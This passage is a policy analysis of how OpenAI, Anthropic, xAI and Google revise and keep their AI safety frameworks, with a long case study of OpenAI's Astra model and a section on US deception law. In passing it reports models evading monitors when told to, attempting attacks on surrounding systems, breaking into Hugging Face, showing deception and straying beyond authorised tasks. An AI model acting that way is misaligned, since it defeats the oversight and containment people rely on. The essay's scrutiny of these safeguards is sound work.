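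In the governance framework, the same abilities put a model in Tier 3, which does not require a halt. OpenAI commits to applying "appropriate" safeguards and to not deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It quantifies the harm it has in mind, such as more than 50 deaths from one incident, but sets no numerical limit on how likely that harm can be before the risk becomes unacceptable. An outsider could confirm that OpenAI had written a justification, but could not show that it had broken these commitments.

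The Preparedness Framework contains the firmer clause, even though no law required the document. OpenAI (2026) describes the framework as including practices that go beyond the company's legal obligations, which would explain the difference. A company may also choose looser wording for a text that a regulator can enforce.

Even the firmer clause lets OpenAI end the halt by writing the Critical safeguard standard itself. The April 2025 text gives examples of safeguards for the High level but none for the Critical level, so OpenAI would write that standard only once it had, or nearly had, a model that needed it.

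Outsiders may be unable to check even an exact numerical threshold. Under the same framework, one sign of Critical ability in AI self-improvement is a model that delivers a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. Nobody could measure that without OpenAI's internal records.

### Ways to change course

OpenAI and Anthropic can each amend their frameworks without anyone else's agreement. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change, and then the chief executive or a delegate decides. The company's leaders also appoint the group's members and can act without it, though the board of directors can reverse their decisions. The Preparedness Framework has no notice period. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to the governance framework, with its reasons, within 30 days of the update, so a new rule could apply for weeks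 before outsiders see it.

Without changing the text, a developer can also decide that no model has reached a threshold. OpenAI sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model has reached one, but its final decision reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Some discretion is sensible because tests can be flawed, and OpenAI has used it cautiously. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in Astra, more than three weeks before the company concluded that the model had them. The text does not require OpenAI to be as cautious in future.

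Anthropic has changed the definition of a threshold as its models approached it. In July 2026 it specified that its threshold for automating AI research would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. The company said it wanted to detect when AI progress starts to speed itself up. That is a reasonable aim, but a reader of the earlier wording could have expected a large speed-up to be enough. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the revised threshold.

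OpenAI's April 2025 framework says OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical abilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

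The public acknowledgement is a real constraint that outsiders can check. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once a careless competitor has made a dangerous ability available, each further release adds less danger. Requiring stronger safeguards than that competitor's is not demanding either, since the competitor's are inadequate. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry.

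OpenAI may not need this provision. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models, among other factors, whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The group could therefore arguably accept weaker safeguards because of a competitor's release without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

### Anthropic's revisions

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind its models, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause.

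That second promise was removed first. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer noted that the March 2025 version omitted it but kept the promise to pause. They found the omission worrying because no other developer's framework they reviewed had included such planning. A company that has budgeted for a pause loses less by pausing, so the deleted promise had made the promise to pause more credible.

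In October 2024 Anthropic replaced several fixed numbers in its testing rules with general requirements. One of those numbers was a sixfold safety margin between its current models and a threshold. It said the science of testing was not mature enough to determine what the margin should be. The revision also made the rules more demanding in one respect, because the company now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold instead of relying on tests chosen in advance.

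The revision of 14 May 2025 is harder to defend because of its timing. Anthropic narrowed the security standard for models past its first weapons threshold, so that it no longer had to protect those models' weights from sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that someone seeking help with a weapon was more likely to trick the model than to steal it. This may well be right, but Anthropic first applied the standard to a model that same month, so it relaxed the requirements just as they began to impose a burden.

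The largest change came on 24 February 2026. Until then, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It had made that commitment without regard to what other developers did. The new policy has no such general promise. In the July wording of the policy, Anthropic promises to delay as needed in two situations:

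- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good, as far as it can tell.

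Neither case covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is probably the most dangerous situation and is the one Anthropic fears. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and neither promise applies without strong evidence.

The definition of "highly capable" narrows the promises further. A model qualifies only if Anthropic concludes it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, but could not automate research, would trigger neither promise to delay. Anthropic does promise safeguards for such a model, and since April it has stated that it may pause in other cases too and would "strongly consider" doing so, but it has not promised to. When Anthropic reworded the research threshold in April and July, it therefore also changed when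 its promises to delay would apply.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the February rewrite. First, its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political mood in the United States had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that the old policy would have required for later models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable states' top-priority hacking operations was "currently not possible".

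Anthropic had never fully defined those later safeguards, which were the most demanding part of the promise it gave up. It points out that it could have kept the promise in name by defining them as something easy. Openly withdrawing the promise was better than that. The company has since tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power, in April, to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

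### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework (PF) in December 2023 and revised it heavily in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and left it to its usage rules. It also moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of research topics and added AI self-improvement to the risks it tracks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch considered the new version clearly better but complained that OpenAI rarely stated how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

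In the same revision OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after it announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, the company said that it would change the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) calls this a rewrite. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says more mildly that the company will "evolve" the framework and needs an approach that extends beyond it. Besides Astra, OpenAI cited an incident in which another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two weeks after announcing the change, apparently without having updated the framework, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release, using the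 thresholds from the April 2025 text.

OpenAI has since published two posts about its current practices, neither of which is a new version of the Preparedness Framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, contains early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough. The company thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. It called full safety cases an aspiration and wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out OpenAI's protections from research to release.

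Some of this material is more specific than the framework. In the August post, OpenAI wrote that if its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An auditor with access to the logs could easily check whether staff complied. But OpenAI presented the rule as part of its "current implementation", and it can change a practice described in a blog post without even following the framework's amendment procedure.

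### Whether a developer should be free to revise its promises

The best argument for letting developers revise their commitments is that people who wrote about these dangers in 2023 could not know how to test for them in 2026. A developer bound to its first text would still be running outdated tests, perhaps with a false sense of safety. Revisions can also add protection, as OpenAI's August changes did.

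This argument supports changing tests, thresholds and safeguards as knowledge improves. It gives much less support for dropping a promise to stop when safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic defends that change by arguing that if one developer paused alone, careless developers would set the pace. Whether this is right depends on how far a pause would set that developer back, and on whether its own models speed up the race by giving competitors a target to match. Any developer can make the same argument, including one that wrongly thinks it is careful. If they all act on it, none of them will stop, even if they would all prefer a general pause.

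Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, and promising to stop if others do is a sensible response to one. For that to work, each company has to be able to see what the others are doing. But Anthropic's promises depend on its own judgement of evidence it expects it will often lack, so a competitor could not rely on them when deciding whether to stop.

Critics object that a promise matters most when it is hard to keep, which is also when its maker most wants to rewrite it. After the February revision, thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now regarded all such commitments by AI companies as worthless. Calling them all worthless goes too far, because Anthropic did build safeguards that it says it developed to comply with its first weapons threshold. But the critics' objection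 is right about the promise to pause. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to stop gives little assurance if it lasts only until competition makes stopping hard.

Requiring notice before a developer loosens its commitments would meet part of the objection. Suppose holding back a model costs a developer $100 million a month and its safeguards will take six months to finish. If the developer can rewrite its promise today, it saves the whole $600 million. If any loosening takes effect only after 90 days, rewriting saves about $300 million. If the safeguards needed less than 90 days, rewriting would save nothing. A promise to pause would therefore hold for the length of the notice period, and governments and customers would have that long to react. The developer could still tighten its rules at once.

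Deciding which changes loosen a policy is difficult in practice. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, about one every five weeks, and described the changes in one of them as "mostly clarificatory". The July change to its research threshold could count as either a clarification or a loosening. A developer that classified its own changes could avoid the waiting period by calling them clarifications, so someone else would have to classify them.

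Requiring outside consent to policy changes would be stronger. Anthropic's board already has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it changes the policy, and a small amendment could require the trust's agreement instead. The trust is part of Anthropic's own structure, however, so a more independent body would give outsiders more assurance. But if that body could bind only one company, it would have to either release the company from its promise to pause or let careless competitors pull ahead. Consent would therefore work best if one body had authority over all the leading developers. Anthropic favours something similar, and writes that outside parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough.

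A developer that had to wait 90 days or win a trustee's vote before changing a promise could still decide, without doing either, that no model had reached the threshold that triggers it.

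## Whether developers have done what they promised

The widest check on whether AI companies keep their safety promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 and 2024. On average, the companies could show that they had done about half of what they promised.

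### The White House commitments

The pledge did not define what would count as keeping it, so the researchers turned its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the pledge's own words. The commitment on research into risks to society, for example, became four questions, including whether a company advances AI safety research and whether it takes steps to protect children. A company earned a point for each question that the researchers could answer "yes" from its own public documents. They left out leaks, press reports, outside analysis and anything that appeared after 2024.

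The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13% (four points). Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, and so did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety. The two groups are largely the same companies, since all six members (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) signed in July 2023. Those six took the top six places, with at least 60% each.

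I would be wrong to conclude from this that early signers are more sincere.

Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off. Forum members probably also gained points directly from their membership, because two of the 30 questions are about a forum or similar mechanism for sharing information.

The companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average score was 17%, or eight points out of a possible 48. The researchers asked whether each company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight points.

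A company could score zero without having broken its word. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the pledge did not require companies to publish evidence, so a company that complied without disclosing it scored the same as one that did nothing. This matters most for the security of model weights, since companies have good reason not to describe their defences to thieves. Some signatories also build few models of their own. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so a signatory that never built one arguably had no obligations under it. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

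High scores can mislead too. Almost any large AI company can show that it "advances AI safety research". The researchers' automated search also covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, six months before anyone signed, so companies could earn points for things they were already doing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after a pledge, what they did about each commitment, partly to show whether the pledge changed what they did. Without such reports, the study mainly measures how much evidence the companies had given the public, which was little given that the pledge was meant to earn the public's trust.

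### xAI's late framework and Google's older evaluation

Under the Seoul commitments, xAI had to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI published a draft made up largely of placeholders that month and a more complete version in August, six months after the deadline. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies and is openly critical of them.

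xAI could reply that the draft met the deadline, and METR did list the company among those with a published policy in March. But the companies at Seoul had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and a placeholder is not a threshold. Gallagher gives no explanation from xAI for the delay.

The August version did contain a clear limit. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will state things it otherwise treats as false. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a bigger danger when the model acts by itself, as coding models often do. An exception is also worth little unless the company writes it down before it sees the score. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking,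 which scored 49%.

It is less clear whether Google has kept its commitment. In its framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer before answering. Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

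The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any evaluations of Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, Google's term for a system card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had probably been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

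If Google ran the further evaluations, it kept its promise to evaluate, and the remaining complaint is that outsiders could not see the results. If Gallagher is right about the underlying model, Google's first answer was also wrong, which would be more serious than late documentation. The published evidence does not settle either point. A better score on puzzles is weak evidence about whether a model can help with weapons or hacking. That is a reason to run the tests, since nobody knows beforehand which other abilities have improved.

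The Midas Project also alleges that OpenAI violated its own safety commitments and California law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

### OpenAI's Astra model

Astra is a harder test of a safety framework than either of these cases, because it reached a level at which OpenAI had promised to stop. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework was in force throughout. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified a Critical standard, and to release the model only with sufficient safeguards. It had also promised to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding, and to add protections during development once it forecast that a model would reach the Critical level. OpenAI was also to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for releasing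 the model.

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from its latest tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its Astra model, and it announced this the next day. It isolated test environments more strictly, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own model could do.

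OpenAI therefore did what it had promised to do before a formal finding. Its announcement went further than the framework, which requires such disclosures only for major deployments. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company acted early enough, because its duty to add protections began when it first forecast that Astra would reach the Critical level, a date only OpenAI knows.

OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. *Path to Astra* explains that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and that OpenAI used the time to repair weaknesses in its training environments. OpenAI might well have done the same without a framework. Because OpenAI described the pause on 18 August alongside the Astra finding, a reader could easily mistake it for the halt that the framework requires.

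OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August. Meanwhile, it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, including some training and evaluation of Astra. On 18 August, many other tasks were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first.

Whether this satisfied the promise to halt depends on when OpenAI specified a Critical standard. The company's strongest argument is that it specified one on 7 August, when it listed its new controls. On that reading, the halt ended as soon as it began, and OpenAI was free to continue any work that met the controls. The company could also argue that "cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that Astra had reached the threshold. It made that finding only on 1 September.

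But the framework contained no Critical standard to compare the August list with. ailabwatch had pointed out in April 2025 that OpenAI had not yet decided how to respond to Critical abilities. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that over the preceding weeks it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, which suggests it was still writing its standard while some work on Astra continued. Someone who read "halt further development" in 2025 would have expected work on the model to stop, except perhaps for what was needed to make it safe. OpenAI instead stopped only the work that failed its new controls. That may have been sensible, because a company cannot test safeguards on a model without running it, but it is a looser rule than the one OpenAI had published.

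On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main evidence. The company's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser, supervised it only for safety, and offered no ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Within 12 hours it also found a way to turn an ordinary user's access to a well-protected operating system into full control.

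Outside testing gave a more mixed result. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One way to meet the threshold is to build working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI could have argued that a browser and an operating system did not count as "many".

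Companies have a strong motive to make that kind of argument. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think Anthropic gave in to that pressure. OpenAI apparently didn't either, which is the best evidence in the episode that it took its framework seriously. The warning on 7 August is stronger evidence than the finding on 1 September, because by September OpenAI had its safeguards ready and was about to release the model, so it had much less reason to avoid calling it Critical.

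OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. It reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92% for the Daybreak Blue version. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also stop some legitimate work on fixing security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

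OpenAI followed the procedure it had promised. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, the company's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI published its test results with a summary of the internal report on safeguards. Two sets of tests supported the leaders' judgement. Four outside firms tried to get past the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. In tests that tempted models to attack the systems around them instead of doing a very hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did.

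There was also evidence against it. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, leaving other filters to catch the rest. OpenAI also searched for and found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, then took steps to block these jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI relies on those monitors to catch whatever the model's training fails to prevent. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

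None of this shows a breach, because OpenAI had promised safeguards that its own leaders considered sufficient. As far as outsiders can tell, it kept its promises about release but followed its promise to halt only loosely. OpenAI wrote most of the rules for developing Astra during August and announced them in blog posts, while the rewrite of its framework was still pending. It had said it expected to update the framework first, which was a prediction rather than a promise. Because it did not, outsiders had no published standard to hold the company to when one was most needed.

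It is also hard to know how much the framework contributed to OpenAI's caution. The Hugging Face incident had just shown what weak containment could lead to, and governments and customers were watching. A fairer test would come when a model crosses a threshold with no recent incident, little outside attention, and a competitor about to release something similar.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

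Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

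The framework may have required this decision. It lets OpenAI count a model's good alignment as one of the safeguards against harm the model causes by itself, so a bad result on alignment tests could leave the safeguards insufficient. But the framework sets no pass mark for those tests, and if OpenAI had released the model, outsiders would have struggled to show that the company had broken a promise. The decision is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's willingness to give up revenue for safety than of the strength of its published commitments.

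The sacrifice was also fairly short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *AI #195* (2026), part of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly review of AI news, records the release. An outsider would need to see both models' results, and the standard OpenAI applied to each, to know whether the newer model was better aligned or the standard had changed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Irregular tested what Astra could do, but checking whether OpenAI had paused the work it said it had paused requires access to the company's records and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI began offering outsiders this kind of access in the autumn of 2026.

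Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and compared it to regulators' practice of placing resident examiners inside large banks. OpenAI announced its own agreements in mid-November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who comes in | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
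| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Each organisation publishes independently |
| What the company can hold back | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, so the terms in the table apply only to METR.

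The comparison with bank examiners is accurate about access but overstates METR's power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it does, and the bank cannot send the examiner home. METR's staff are at Anthropic by the company's invitation, and their main way to put pressure on it is to publish. Publishing still gives them some influence, because a company that ended the arrangement after a critical report would have to explain why.

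If such evaluators had been at OpenAI in August with a suitable scope, they could have answered the factual questions about Astra: when the company first forecast Critical abilities, when it finished writing its new security standard, and which training runs continued before then. They would have had more trouble deciding whether the safeguards were sufficient, because OpenAI never defined "sufficient". They could have offered only an opinion on that, though an independent opinion would have been useful.

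The right to request delays could keep a report from coming out before the decision it is about. Astra was released only 27 days after OpenAI's warning about it, so a report held for a month at OpenAI's request would have come out too late. Redactions are a smaller worry if they are as narrow as Anthropic says, since readers who know something is missing can at least ask about it.

METR now has people inside both companies. Confidentiality presumably prevents it from telling either one what it sees at the other, but its published reports could give each some idea of whether its competitor is keeping its promises. Anthropic's conditional promises to delay depend on that kind of information. But much of the checking would then depend on one nonprofit, which needs both companies' continued cooperation.

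Under the September White House pledge, Google and xAI are due to hire external auditors by the end of the year. An auditor with access to Google's records could quickly find out which model Deep Think was running on in February and when Google evaluated it.

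## When breaking a published safety promise is unlawful deception

Consumer protection authorities can sometimes punish a developer for breaking its safety framework, whereas an auditor can only report the breach. In the United States, a company breaks the law if it misleads the public about something that matters to its customers, even if no law required it to address the subject. Ten states have sued OpenAI since June 2026, largely under laws against such deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

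### What the law counts as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce but does not define "deceptive". In October 1983 the FTC's chairman, James Miller, explained the agency's approach in a letter to Congress now known as the Policy Statement on Deception. The agency has to show three things:

1. The company made a representation, left something out or followed a practice that was likely to mislead.
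2. It was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought or how they used it.

The first element covers omissions as well as statements. A developer that publishes its reassuring test results and leaves out the alarming ones can deceive readers even if everything it writes is true. According to *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary on the White House commitments, the FTC can act on promises whether they appear in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public forum.

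The FTC judges a statement by the overall impression it makes, so small print may not correct a misleading headline. If the company was addressing a particular group, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would take the statement. A hospital's technology buyers reading a safety framework will notice qualifications that most ChatGPT users would miss. If a sentence has two reasonable readings and one is false, the company is responsible for the false one.

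The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it generally treats claims about health and safety as material too.

Under this test, the FTC does not have to find a customer who read the statement, believed it and lost money as a result. It is enough that the statement was likely to mislead, because the agency's job is to stop misleading practices, preferably before they do much damage. Materiality partly replaces the proof of reliance needed in a private lawsuit, because if a false claim concerns something that affects people's choices, some of them will probably choose differently. The FTC also does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Since so few users have ever opened a safety framework, deception law suits these documents better than most private claims do.

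The FTC's main weakness is that in most deception cases it cannot fine a company for a first offence. It can order the company to stop, and can collect fines only if the company then breaks the order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the agency's usual way of recovering consumers' money through the courts. Breaking an order can be very expensive. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had broken a 2012 privacy order. A developer would therefore have fairly little to fear from the FTC, apart from the publicity, until it was under an order.

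### How privacy policies became enforceable

When American websites began posting privacy policies in the 1990s, no general federal law required them to, but the FTC treated the policies as representations to users. In 1998 it charged GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, with passing on members' details that it had promised not to share without permission, and GeoCities settled.

The Toysmart case is closer to that of a broken safety framework because the promise was about the company's future conduct. Toysmart, an online toy shop, had told customers that it would never share their information with a third party, and it may well have meant this at the time. In 2000 the company failed and offered its customer list for sale, and the FTC sued it for deception.

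A broken promise can be deceptive in two ways. The company may never have intended to keep it, which is hard to prove. Or the company may leave the promise on its website while doing something else, which misleads readers about its current practices. The second is easier to prove, and developers could face this claim over their safety frameworks because they write much of them in the present tense, as in OpenAI's "We do not deploy models".

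Openly amending the promise usually solves that problem, because the text and the practice match again. Anthropic's withdrawal of its general promise to pause would therefore be hard to challenge. People who have already given something up under the old terms may be an exception. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses. The company had promised not to rent out customers' information without their consent, then rewrote its policy to allow this and applied the new policy to information it had collected under the old one. The FTC called that unfair, and Gateway settled. A hospital that signed a three-year contract because of a developer's promises could try a similar argument if the developer dropped them. But the hospital might be able to change suppliers, while Gateway's customers could not take their information back.

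The FTC has also enforced promises to follow rules that an industry or a group of companies adopted voluntarily. It brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor, a voluntary arrangement for moving Europeans' data to the United States. Four days after the White House announced its first AI commitments, the 2023 commentary used these cases to argue that the FTC could enforce those commitments too. The author admitted that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the companies leeway, but thought that some promises, such as testing for a list of risks, were definite enough to enforce at once.

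The argument is sound within its limits, but most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, as the same commentary concedes, so judges have tested the theory in only a minority of them. A large AI developer would have the money and motive to contest a case in court rather than settle.

### Statements about how a company behaves

Unlike a privacy policy, which tells customers what will happen to their own data, a safety framework mostly tells the public how a company runs its laboratory. The company could argue that the framework is a contribution to public debate, which the First Amendment protects much more strongly than advertising. The government may prohibit false or misleading advertising altogether.

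The leading case is *Kasky v. Nike*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2002. In the late 1990s critics accused Nike of tolerating terrible conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said, among other things, that the workers earned at least what local law required and were protected from abuse. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued, alleging that these statements were false.

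The court ruled four to three that Kasky's lawsuit could go ahead. It looked at who was speaking, to whom, and about what. Nike was a business, and its audience included people who bought its products or might influence those who did. To maintain its sales, it was making factual claims about its own operations, which it was in a position to check. The court therefore treated the claims as commercial speech, even though they were part of a public controversy and did not appear in advertisements. Nike's opinions on globalisation, or on the standards companies should observe abroad, remained fully protected.

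A safety framework contains the same two kinds of statement. Anthropic's argument that the world might be less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued is an opinion on policy, but its descriptions of the protections on its own models are factual claims about its operations, as Nike's were.

*Kasky* binds only California's courts, and three of the seven judges dissented. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the constitutional question. Nike settled that year for $1.5 million, so no court ruled on whether its statements were true.

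### Puffery, and three promises put to the test

A company can praise itself without legal risk if the praise is vague enough. Puffery is praise or aspiration that no sensible person would treat as a factual claim. In 2000, a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery when it stood alone. A court would probably also treat a developer's statement that it is deeply committed to safety as puffery.

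Vague language does not protect a company that also makes a factual claim. Twitter told users that it was very concerned about the confidentiality of their personal information and that it used measures designed to prevent unauthorised access. After hackers twice gained administrative control of its systems, the FTC charged it with deception, and Twitter settled in 2010. The statement of concern was probably puffery, but the FTC could check whether Twitter had reasonable security measures.

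Three statements from the developers' own documents would fare very differently.

Anthropic's statement "We intend for our Risk Reports to be direct, candid, and informative" is the vaguest. "Informative" is close to puffery, and the sentence only expresses an intention. An enforcer would have a weak case unless it found, for example, that Anthropic had deliberately left a serious incident out of a report. The case would then rest mainly on the omission, and the word "candid" would make the omission look worse.

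OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level, until it has specified suitable safeguards, is more definite. In August 2026 the company stopped some work on its Astra model and continued other work under new controls. An enforcer could argue that a reasonable reader would expect nearly all development to stop. If both that reading and a narrower one were reasonable, it would not matter that OpenAI meant the narrower one. OpenAI could answer that it listed its new controls on the day it announced its concern, and that it told the public about the continuing work in mid-August. That disclosure would be a good defence from mid-August on. The enforcer would also have to show that customers cared whether the halt was full or partial, which is doubtful.

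xAI's promise not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test is the most precise, and the coding model it released a week later scored well above that limit. The claim was express and numerical. xAI's reply that the limit did not cover coding models helps only if a reasonable reader would have known about the exception. A chatbot's honesty also plainly matters to the people who use it. If xAI published no such exception before the release, this looks like the sort of mismatch that the FTC pursued in its privacy cases.

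A precise promise must also matter to customers' choices. Anthropic's promise to publish a risk report every three to six months is equally easy to check, but few customers would choose a different model because a report was a month late.

The three examples also show that deception law can discourage developers from making specific promises. xAI is the most exposed of the three companies because it published a number. A developer that wants to avoid such cases can write less or be vaguer, unless another law requires it to be specific.

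### What California's law adds

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and each of the three is a separate ground for a lawsuit. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. California's courts have never fully agreed on a definition of "unfair", though they usually weigh the harm a practice does against the reasons for it. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public, even if the business did not intend to defraud anyone. This test is close to the one the FTC uses.

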